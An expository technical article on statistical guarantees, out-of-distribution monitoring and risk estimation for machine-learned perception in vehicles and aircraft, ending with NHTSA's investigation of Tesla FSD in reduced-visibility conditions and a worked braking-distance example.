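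The usual way to estimate the weights is to train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from field inputs. An input's weight is then proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the input came from the field. Tibshirani and colleagues found that a random forest sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, so they capped it at 0.99, which limits the weight to 99. In the car example, such a cap would treat a sign never seen before as if it were only rare, and with a large enough calibration set the monitor could accept it.

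The researchers tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, using intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals did so 90.2% of the time without a shift, but only 82.2% after the researchers resampled the test data to favour certain inputs. Weighting brought the rate back up to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. These conditions were favourable because each measurement had only five input variables, and the shifted test set was resampled from existing data, so it could not contain a new kind of input.

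Estimating a ratio of densities over whole images is much harder. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using a simpler variable if it accounts for the whole shift. In the fog example, the developer needed only the share of foggy signs, but this works only if fog on the new route looks like fog in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) provides a guarantee for every shift in a chosen class, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which one will occur. The class could include every mixture of clear, foggy and wet signs, but the guarantee would still not cover a sign from outside the calibration source.

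### Allowing a margin for the shift

Another approach accepts that the new inputs differ and calculates how much of the guarantee can be lost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, consider prediction sets, which should contain the correct answer with probability $1-\alpha$. They prove that this probability falls by at most

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,d_{\text{TV}}(Z,Z^{i})}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i},$$

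where $Z$ is the sequence of calibration inputs followed by the new one, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new input and calibration input $i$ swapped, and $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes in advance. Against gradual drift, a developer might give each input 99% of the weight of the next more recent one. If the data turn out to be exchangeable after all, the weights cost nothing in validity.

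A similar but simpler bound applies to a monitor with a fixed threshold. Changing the source of accepted inputs can raise the error rate by at most the distance between the old and new sources. In the example with 2% of unfamiliar signs, the distance is 0.02, so the limit is $0.85\%+2\%=2.85\%$, above the actual 1.7%. But the developer would have to know that the distance is at most 0.02. For a large shift, the limit is too loose to be useful. When the share of foggy signs rises from 5% to 50%, the distance is 0.45 and the limit is about 46%, while reweighting gives an estimated error rate of 2.6%.

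Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningless when the bound is very large. They recommend the method when the developer knows something in advance about how the data drift, even if only qualitatively. Lower weights on old data reduce the possible loss but leave fewer useful inputs. If all weights are zero, the guarantee holds perfectly because every prediction set contains every possible answer.

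The version of the bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for conformal risk control sums the distances instead of averaging them. For 2,000 calibration inputs, each at a distance of only 0.001, it allows an additional loss of $2B$, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed $B$.

Total variation can also overstate a shift that hardly matters. Suppose calibration scores take the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 with equal probability, and every new score is 0.001 higher. The two sources never produce the same score, so their total variation distance is 1. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is only 0.1. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to derive bounds that are generally tighter. In one of its examples, the new bounds can guarantee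 that an interval contains the true value 90% of the time, while the older bounds cannot do so at any setting.

Neither distance helps if the developer computes it from scores and the new signs get scores similar to those of familiar signs, as the "30t" weight limit may. To measure a distance that reflects the misreadings, the developer would need correct labels from the new route.

### Adjusting after every answer

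Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method produces a prediction set at each step $t$, then checks whether the set contained the correct answer. If it did not, $\text{err}_t$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The method then adjusts the nominal error level for the next step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

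With a target $\alpha$ of 10% and their step size $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the level settles only if about one set in ten fails. After $T$ steps, whatever the data,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

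For $T=2000$ and a starting level of 10%, the right-hand side is about 9 percentage points, so the share of misses is only guaranteed to be between 1% and 19%. After 20,000 steps, the margin is 0.9 points.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee, because it concerns an average over the whole stream. The guarantee could still hold if all the misses fell in foggy weeks. A larger step size adapts faster but can make the prediction sets swing between too large and too small.

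Gibbs and Candès tested the method on real share-price data, in which daily volatility changed over time. A standard financial model, refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days, predicted the square of the next day's return, and the intervals around the predictions were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They measured how often the intervals did so in moving windows of 500 days. With a fixed error level, the rate strayed far from 90%, and the intervals for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, the rate stayed within the range expected by chance if each day had an independent 10% probability of a miss.

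The paper's main graph shows four stocks, which the researchers selected from 12 because the fixed method clearly failed on them. The graph therefore exaggerates how often the adaptive method is needed, although they report that it did well on all 12. Barber and colleagues saw a similar failure in data on Australian electricity use. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a substantial period, while their weighted version stayed close to it.

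The adaptive method suits share prices because the correct answer is known a day later, whereas a car on the road gets no labels for the signs it reads. A stored map or a person reviewing recordings could supply some labels, but often too late to adjust the next prediction.

### Tracking the error rate in use

A manufacturer that can label a sample of recorded signs may prefer to leave the threshold alone and raise an alarm when the classifier gets worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) pursue this goal in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes their aim as detecting only changes that raise the expected loss by enough to matter. For example, fog that the classifier can handle should not cause an alarm.

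Repeating the binomial test after every new label would not work, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. A betting scheme like the conformal martingale avoids this problem. To test whether the selective risk is still at most 0.85% against the possibility that it has doubled to 1.7%, the scheme starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 2 after each error and by $0.983/0.9915\approx0.991$ after each correct reading. As long as the probability of an error never exceeds 0.85%, whatever happened before, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The manufacturer can therefore check the capital after every sign and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

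If the error rate has risen to 1.7%, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.0033 per sign on average, so raising an alarm takes roughly 900 labelled signs. At an error rate of 5%, it takes about 110. The 2023 paper similarly proves that the expected delay of its own method is inversely related to the increase in loss.

These are labelled signs, so the delay on the road depends on how many signs the manufacturer labels. If reviewers check a random one in a hundred accepted signs, the fleet will have accepted about 90,000 signs and misread about 1,500 of them before a typical alarm at 1.7%. The sample must be random, because reviewers who mainly check signs with high scores will overlook the confident mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses an approach that generally supplements a few true labels with many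 predicted ones. This could shorten the delay if there are enough true labels to correct the errors in the predicted ones.

*WATCH* (2025) combines a conformal martingale with reweighting. A weighted p-value replaces the count of calibration scores with a sum of weights:

$$p=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)}.$$

Suppose 1,000 calibration signs include 50 in fog, half of the signs on the new route are in fog, and the weights are again 0.53 for clear signs and 10 for foggy ones. A new foggy sign scores higher than every clear calibration sign, but 20 foggy calibration signs score at least as high as it does. The ordinary p-value is $21/1001\approx0.02$, which would multiply the capital of a martingale with $\varepsilon=0.5$ by about 3.5. The weighted p-value is $210/1010\approx0.21$, which multiplies it by only 1.1. The expected increase in fog therefore causes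 little growth, and the capital should rise quickly only when the inputs change in a way that the weights do not correct for.

Such a monitor needs no labels if its score depends only on the image, so it can respond sooner than one that counts errors. Its weak point is again the estimate of the weights. If the system keeps updating them from recent inputs, it may treat foreign signs as another expected change and stop reacting to them. A monitor based only on images would also miss signs that score like familiar ones, such as the "30t" weight limit. A reviewer with the correct labels would find these errors.

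## Estimating the risk of harm from the component

To estimate how often the car will hurt someone, a manufacturer needs more than a limit on the error rate of accepted predictions. It also needs to know how often each kind of input occurs on the road and the consequences of each kind of mistake, including needless fallbacks.

### Three sources of harm

An unfamiliar sign causes harm only if the monitor accepts it, the classifier misreads it and the misreading has a harmful consequence. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD signs, $m$ the miss rate, $w$ the probability that the classifier misreads a missed sign, and $h$ the probability that a misreading causes harm. Suppose one sign in 10,000 is OOD, the monitor misses 20% of those, the classifier misreads half of the missed ones, and 1% of misreadings cause harm. The risk per sign is then

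$$\pi\,m\,w\,h=10^{-4}\times0.2\times0.5\times0.01=10^{-7}.$$

At 100 signs an hour, this is $10^{-5}$ harmful events per hour, or one in 100,000 hours of driving. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have ten harmful events a day in total.

Familiar signs add to this in two ways. The classifier misreads some signs the monitor accepts, and the monitor triggers a fallback for some signs the classifier reads correctly. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate (here 5%), $e$ the selective risk on familiar signs (0.5%), and $g$ the probability that a fallback causes harm (one in a million).

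| Source of harm | Risk per sign | Harmful events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Missed OOD signs that the classifier misreads | $\pi m w h$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Accepted familiar signs that the classifier misreads | $(1-\pi)(1-f)\,e\,h$ | $4.75\times10^{-3}$ |
| Fallbacks after alarms | $[(1-\pi)f+\pi(1-m)]\,g$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |

In this example, misread familiar signs cause 475 times as much harm as missed OOD signs, because familiar signs are much more common. Such a car would cause harm about once every 210 hours, which no manufacturer could accept. To bring the risk from familiar signs down to $10^{-5}$ per hour at the same error rate, only one misreading in 47,500 could cause harm. Later frames, a stored map or the driver would have to correct nearly all the others.

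The monitor raises about five false alarms an hour. An OOD sign appears once in 100 hours and the monitor catches 80% of them, so in 125 hours it raises one true alarm and about 625 false ones. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, note that a needless stop is probably less serious than hitting a pedestrian, but needless stops are far more frequent. Without the monitor, OOD signs would cause $5\times10^{-5}$ harmful events per hour, so the monitor prevents $4\times10^{-5}$ per hour. If more than about one fallback in 125,000 caused harm, the fallbacks would cause more harm than the monitor prevents by catching OOD signs. The monitor could still be worthwhile if it also rejected many misread familiar signs.

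### How rare unfamiliar signs are

The risk from missed OOD signs is proportional to the share of all signs that are OOD. If this share is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the risk rises from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ per hour. If it is 3%, as on the route in the earlier example of selective risk, the risk is 300 times the original estimate.

A benchmark can't provide the share of road signs that are OOD, because its designers choose how many OOD images to include. The manufacturer has to have people check a random sample of signs from the road. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 signs and find one OOD sign. Their best estimate is one in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. With the other factors fixed, the risk could be between $2.5\times10^{-7}$ and $5.6\times10^{-5}$ per hour. This calculation assumes that the sample represents the roads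 customers will drive on.

Estimating how often OOD signs occur requires checking the signs themselves, because the number of alarms barely changes with their frequency. With one OOD sign in 10,000, the monitor raises an average of 5.008 alarms an hour, and with ten times as many, it raises 5.075. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.1%, perhaps because of wet weather, would add more alarms than a tenfold rise in OOD signs.

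### Misses and misreadings on the same signs

The factor $w$ refers to signs that the monitor has missed. If a developer measures it on all OOD signs instead, multiplying it by the miss rate is correct only if misses and misreadings are independent. In the example, 10% of OOD signs are both missed and misread if the two are independent. If the classifier misreads every sign that the monitor misses, the share is 20% and the risk doubles.

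The possible error from assuming independence is much larger when both rates are low. If the classifier misreads 1% of OOD signs and the monitor misses 1%, both fail on one OOD sign in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but on one in 100 if they fail on the same signs. They are likely to fail on the same signs when the monitor uses the classifier's features. A network that ignores the "t" on a "30t" weight limit mislabels the sign and also gives it an ordinary score. A stored map or a separate sensor has less in common with the classifier, although an outdated map would not help with a new sign.

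Software engineers have met the same problem with fault-tolerant designs in which several teams write separate programs for one task and the system compares the results. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at very low failure rates. If two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Checking that rate would take about as long as testing the combined system directly.

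### What failure-free driving can support

A manufacturer could avoid estimating the separate factors by counting harmful events in real driving. Butler and Finelli explain why statistics apply to software at all. A program doesn't wear out, but its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order, so its failures also occur at random. If each input causes a failure with a constant probability $p$ and $K$ inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

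$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx1-e^{-Kpt}.$$

For $p=10^{-7}$ and $K=100$, the failure rate $Kp$ is $10^{-5}$ per hour. The probability of no failure falls to 5% after about 300,000 hours, so a test of that length without a harmful event supports a rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour with 95% confidence. One car would have to drive continuously for 34 years to complete this test, while a hundred cars would take about four months. If the plan allowed for one harmful event, the test would have to last about 474,000 hours.

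Stricter targets quickly make testing impractical. According to Butler and Finelli, engineers have traditionally required life-critical systems to have a failure probability of about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for missions of one to ten hours. At $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is $10^{10}$ hours, so a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

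Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that rigorous evidence of meeting them is usually missing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the reliability levels with a scientific justification are relatively modest. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but that this limit is not low enough for systems such as avionics.

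Ashmore (2014) is more positive in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that a numerical estimate is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require one, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The car's target of $10^{-5}$ per hour is in Butler and Finelli's moderate reliability range, $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$, where long tests are at least conceivable.

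Replaying recorded images is faster than driving. Butler and Finelli show that test time falls sharply if a system rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. For a target of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission and 0.1 seconds per test input, the expected test time to the first failure is 1.1 million years if the system receives ten inputs per second in use, but 31.7 years if it receives one per hour. The sign classifier would encounter 30 million signs in 300,000 hours of driving, which a computer could process in 35 days at 0.1 seconds each. Collecting 30 million different signs and labelling them correctly is the difficult part. Testers also can't tell from a recording whether a misreading would have caused an accident, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car.

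Testing only part of the chain takes less data. If 300,000 randomly chosen signs include none that is OOD, missed and misread, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 100,000 signs. The test requires 3,000 hours of driving. Multiplying the limit by the 1% chance of harm gives $10^{-7}$ per sign, the same risk as before. The test is a hundred times shorter only because the developer assumes the 1% instead of measuring it.

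Correcting the software after each failure doesn't avoid the problem. Reliability growth models are meant to predict the failure rate of the corrected program from the failures so far. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In the first, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after one correction to 0.08% after six. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission at ten inputs per second, and that finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The failure rate of a retrained neural network is even harder to extrapolate, since retraining can introduce errors on signs that the old version classified correctly.

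All these test times apply only if the conditions stay the same. Suppose the car causes harm at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour on ordinary routes and $10^{-3}$ on routes with many foreign signs, which make up 0.1% of test driving. The average rate during the test is $2\times10^{-6}$, and the probability of no harmful event in 300,000 hours is 55%. If customers then do 10% of their driving on such routes, the rate rises to $10^{-4}$ per hour, ten times the limit that the test seemed to support.

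### Operational profiles and prior beliefs

An operational profile makes such differences explicit. It lists the kinds of input that a system will receive and the share of each, so the developer can test every kind separately and weight the results:

$$\hat p=\sum_i q_i\,\hat p_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of kind $i$ in use and $\hat p_i$ its estimated failure probability. When driving habits change, the developer can update the shares without repeating the tests, as in the earlier fog example, but a kind of sign missing from the list still has no estimate.

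Many kinds of input will cause no failures in testing, and their estimated failure probability then depends on a prior, the belief that the developer starts with. A common choice treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, this gives an estimate of $(k+1)/(n+2)$, known as Laplace's rule of succession. If 100,000 test signs cause no failure, the estimate is about one in 100,000. If the developer divides the same signs into 1,000 kinds with 100 tests each, the estimate for every kind is $1/102$, so the weighted average is also $1/102$, nearly a thousand times higher from the same data. This happens because 1,000 independent priors of this sort together amount to near certainty that about half of all inputs cause a failure, even though each prior looks neutral on its own.

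Conservative Bayesian inference asks the developer for less. Instead of specifying a whole prior distribution, the developer states only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value $\lambda_0$. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. To support the claim that the rate is at most $\lambda^*$, the worst case places the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\lambda_0$ and the rest just above $\lambda^*$. After $T$ hours without failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

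$$\frac{\theta e^{-\lambda_0T}}{\theta e^{-\lambda_0T}+(1-\theta)e^{-\lambda^*T}}.$$

For $\lambda^*=10^{-5}$ and $\lambda_0=10^{-6}$ per hour, a developer who starts with $\theta=0.5$ needs 327,000 failure-free hours for 95% confidence, slightly more than without any prior. The developer needs only 83,000 hours with $\theta=0.9$, and no testing with $\theta=0.95$.

The method removes arbitrary assumptions about the shape of the prior, but the answer still depends heavily on $\theta$, which has to come from an argument about how carefully the developer built and checked the system. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that even intensive and expensive analyses are often wrong when they claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable. In addition, if confidence in a learned component comes from tests on familiar signs, it is no evidence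 about unfamiliar ones.

### Risk estimates during operation

Fixed estimates give an average over many hours, but the risk at a given moment may be far higher, for example when a camera is blocked. The Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, provided funding for the three approaches to estimating current risk described below. All their measured results come from simulations. According to Ellis and colleagues, the programme sought continual assurance for systems with learned components, using formal methods (mathematical proofs of correctness) at design time and monitors during operation. They credit it with advancing both fields but say it remains unclear how the methods fit into the wider engineering process.

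Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, start from a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of hazard analysis. Threats stand on the left, the loss of control in the middle and its consequences on the right, with barriers in between that may stop the chain of events. If $r$ is the rate of a threat, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the probabilities that two successive barriers work, the rate of the consequence is

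$$r\,(1-b_1)(1-b_2).$$

Suppose an obstacle appears once a minute, the driving network avoids 90% of obstacles, and emergency braking prevents 80% of the remaining collisions. The collision rate is then 0.02 per minute. If an OOD alarm lowers the network's estimated success rate to 50%, the estimated collision rate rises to 0.1 per minute.

Hartsell and colleagues applied this to a car in the driving simulator CARLA, where the threats were pedestrians and other vehicles. The driving network used three cameras, while emergency braking used radar. Six simple detectors checked the cameras for blur and blockage. An autoencoder combined with a conformal martingale, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos tested, was used to detect unfamiliar scenes, such as very bright ones. To find out how the network's success depended on these monitors, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenes with vehicles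 as the only threat and applied Laplace's rule to each camera detector.

The researchers then compared the estimates with actual collisions in 608 simulated scenes. The estimates followed the number of collisions fairly well, but those above one collision per minute were too high. The changing estimates also fitted the results better than a constant rate did, even though the researchers set the constant to the true average of all the scenes. They report a "likelihood ratio" of 30.9, but this is the difference between two log-likelihoods. The actual ratio is about $3\times10^{13}$. Spread over 608 scenes, this means the changing estimates made the outcome of a typical scene only about 5% more probable than the constant rate did.

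The simulated car was also far less safe than a production car. It had 0.829 collisions per minute, or about 50 an hour, which is five million times the target of $10^{-5}$ per hour. The researchers acknowledge that random sampling worked because collisions were so common, and that rare accidents would require a more targeted search. Even if the network had coped with all 300 scenes, its estimated failure probability under Laplace's rule would still have been $1/302$, or 0.3%. The simulator also determined how often threats appeared, whereas for a real car this frequency is as uncertain as the share of unfamiliar signs.

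The method assumes that barriers fail independently once the current state is known. Rain can affect both cameras and radar without violating this assumption, as long as the system measures the rain. But when the state is uncertain, the published formula averages the failure probabilities before and after the loss of control separately, then multiplies the averages. If it rains half the time, and each of two barriers fails 50% of the time in rain and 1% otherwise, both fail in 12.5% of cases, but the formula gives 6.5%. The car experiment avoided this error because the system received exact information about the weather.

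The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs raised the time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. In a second simulation, an underwater vehicle lost part of its thrust, and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 25%, then fell to 15% after the vehicle adjusted its controls. Hartsell and colleagues had not yet checked these figures against a large number of runs.

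### Assurance measures for a taxiing aircraft

Another approach estimates the probability that a system currently has a required property. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) calls this an assurance measure. Its example is a network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft's nose wheel is from the runway centreline. A second model, a Gaussian process, was trained to predict the network's error on each image, with a standard deviation to express the uncertainty of that prediction.

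The network was trained on images from a flight simulator in clear weather at noon, and the Gaussian process was trained on 600 images taken at noon in clear or overcast weather. On other images from those conditions, 68% of the network's errors were within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% were within two, compared with 68% and 95% for a normal distribution. The standard deviations were noticeably larger in fog and in the evening, so they could serve as an OOD score. But they also rose for about the first 350 images of a clear noon drive, and some errors there were more than two standard deviations from the prediction. The researchers suspect that the 600 training images did not represent even the familiar conditions well enough.

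An aircraft can leave the centreline even when its perception network is accurate. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) therefore estimates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities change over time. The model forecasts the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead from its earlier position, the perception network's estimates, the current image and an OOD alarm. When the alarm sounds, the model gives the image less weight.

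The system treats the aircraft as too far from the line when the estimated probability that it is too far reaches 30%. The researchers and their industrial partners used engineering judgement to choose this threshold, balancing the danger of leaving the runway against stopping too often. The table compares the model with the perception network alone, which treats the aircraft as too far out when its estimate of the distance from the line reaches 2 metres. The first three rows are for a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two are for one trained on morning images.

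| Test conditions | Too far out: network | Too far out: model | Within 2 m: network | Within 2 m: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Overcast, 7:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

On overcast images at 12:15, the perception network detected only 1% of the positions beyond 2 metres, while the model detected 99%. However, the model also wrongly rejected 20% of the acceptable positions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the OOD alarm, so part of the improvement may come from the model's own image classifier, a set of 280 decision trees.

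The system turned the probabilities into commands to continue, slow down or stop, and the researchers built a display for the aircraft's safety crew. The 30% threshold is suitable for such decisions, but it is not a limit on the risk of harm. Setting that limit would also require the probability that an aircraft 2 metres from the line goes on to leave the runway.

### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

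Formal verification can prove that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold, for example that it starts in a suitable position and moves as its mathematical model predicts. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses one monitor per assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, then combines the estimates. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so estimates of 90% and 80% give 72% confidence that both assumptions hold.

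This is useful only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that the system is safe in about 72% of the cases where the confidence is 72%. Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems. The first was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must gain momentum to climb a hill, with 2,002 runs. The second was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with 194 runs. The AUROC measures how well the confidence separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones, and the calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the confidence and the actual share of safe outcomes.

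| Confidence from | Car: AUROC | Car: calibration error | Underwater: AUROC | Underwater: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.70 | 28.5 | 0.80 | 11.1 |
| Model monitor | 0.67 | 24.1 | 0.66 | 23.9 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 12.9 | 0.82 | 10.7 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 12.9 | 0.83 | 7.9 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 32.8 | 0.92 | 14.0 |

The product was clearly better than either monitor for the mountain car but hardly better than the state monitor for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate can use patterns in how the two monitors behave together, but they need joint data from both, whereas the product allows separate teams to develop the monitors. Even the product overstated safety by about 18 points in its worst range of confidence. Giving more weight to overconfident errors during calibration removed this overstatement for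 the underwater vehicle but produced an average calibration error of 31 points. It made almost no difference for the mountain car. Errors of this size are tolerable in an early warning but far too large to support a claim of $10^{-5}$ per hour.

The mathematical guarantees for the product require the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues describe this as cautious unless the violations share a cause. But when two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause seems to make the product more cautious. If each holds 90% of the time and they always fail together, both hold 90% of the time, so the product of 81% is too low. Shared causes are dangerous when the proof needs only one of two assumptions to hold, for example, that at least one of two cameras can see the sign. If each camera works 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works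 99% of the time. If they fail only together, because of fog, the figure is 90%, and the car lacks a usable image ten times as often as the calculation predicts.

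## Two road-vehicle cases: blinded cameras and flooded streets

A car can fail on the road because its sensors deliver poor data, because its software doesn't detect the problem, because the alarm comes too late, or because the fallback doesn't make the car safe. Two cases in the files of the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), show failures at different steps. One involves Tesla cars with dazzled or obscured cameras, and the other a Waymo robotaxi on a flooded road. The public files don't describe either detector's algorithm, so neither case is a test of the softmax, Mahalanobis or any other published score.

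### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added software called degradation detection, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles after four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One crash killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years. The defect is still an allegation, and according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, NHTSA must complete the engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

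NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the engineering analysis, lists nine crashes and six more that may be related. It gives report numbers for seven of the nine, which matches its summary table, where seven crashes are attributed to mandatory crash reports or the media and two to the manufacturer. The injury figures are harder to reconcile, because the table shows two crashes with injuries but only one injured person, in addition to one death.

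NHTSA's main concern is that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA selected all nine crashes because sensing was poor. Its summary joins missed conditions and late alerts with "and/or", so it is unclear how many crashes involved each failure or both.

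Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, although in March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. According to NHTSA's closing document for the first evaluation, Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The agency has asked for the test results behind this statement.

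In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks about two versions of a "Vision Failsafe", including the size of their training sets, the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, the classification threshold, and the counts of correct and false detections. These questions suggest a classifier trained on labelled examples of poor visibility, which would be closer to outlier exposure than to a post-hoc score. But NHTSA also asks Tesla to describe the algorithm, and outsiders can't check the answer. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

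NHTSA also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether these changes made the system miss more real cases of it. Tesla requested more time, and NHTSA moved the deadline for this question from 12 August to 23 September 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

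The system relies on the driver to take over when it fails, so the form of the alert matters as well. According to NHTSA's letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen could miss a silent message. The agency has asked Tesla to explain why it made the changes and to provide any studies of their effect on drivers.

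Tesla's publicity may also influence how closely drivers watch the road. NHTSA (2025) told Tesla that some of the company's material implies that the car can operate safely without the driver continuously monitoring it. In the 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to clarify 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". These statements do not establish that any particular driver in the nine crashes was inattentive. NHTSA writes only that the drivers may have been unaware that the system had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

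### When a correct alert comes too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h (67 mph), or 30 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle that its cameras can't see because of glare. After an alert, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance needed to stop is

$$d=v\,t_{\text{react}}+\frac{v^2}{2a}=30\times1.5+\frac{30^2}{2\times7}\approx45+64=109\text{ metres}.$$

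At 108 km/h, the car covers this distance in 3.6 seconds, so braking alone can't prevent the collision if the alert comes with less time than that remaining. The table shows the speed at impact for this driver and for one who takes 2.5 seconds to react, perhaps after looking away from the road. The first column is the time until the car would reach the obstacle without braking.

| Time of alert | Distance left | Impact speed, 1.5 s reaction | Impact speed, 2.5 s reaction |
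|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s before | 30 m | 108 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 2 s before | 60 m | 95 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 3 s before | 90 m | 59 km/h | 95 km/h |
| 4 s before | 120 m | No impact | 59 km/h |
| 5 s before | 150 m | No impact | No impact |

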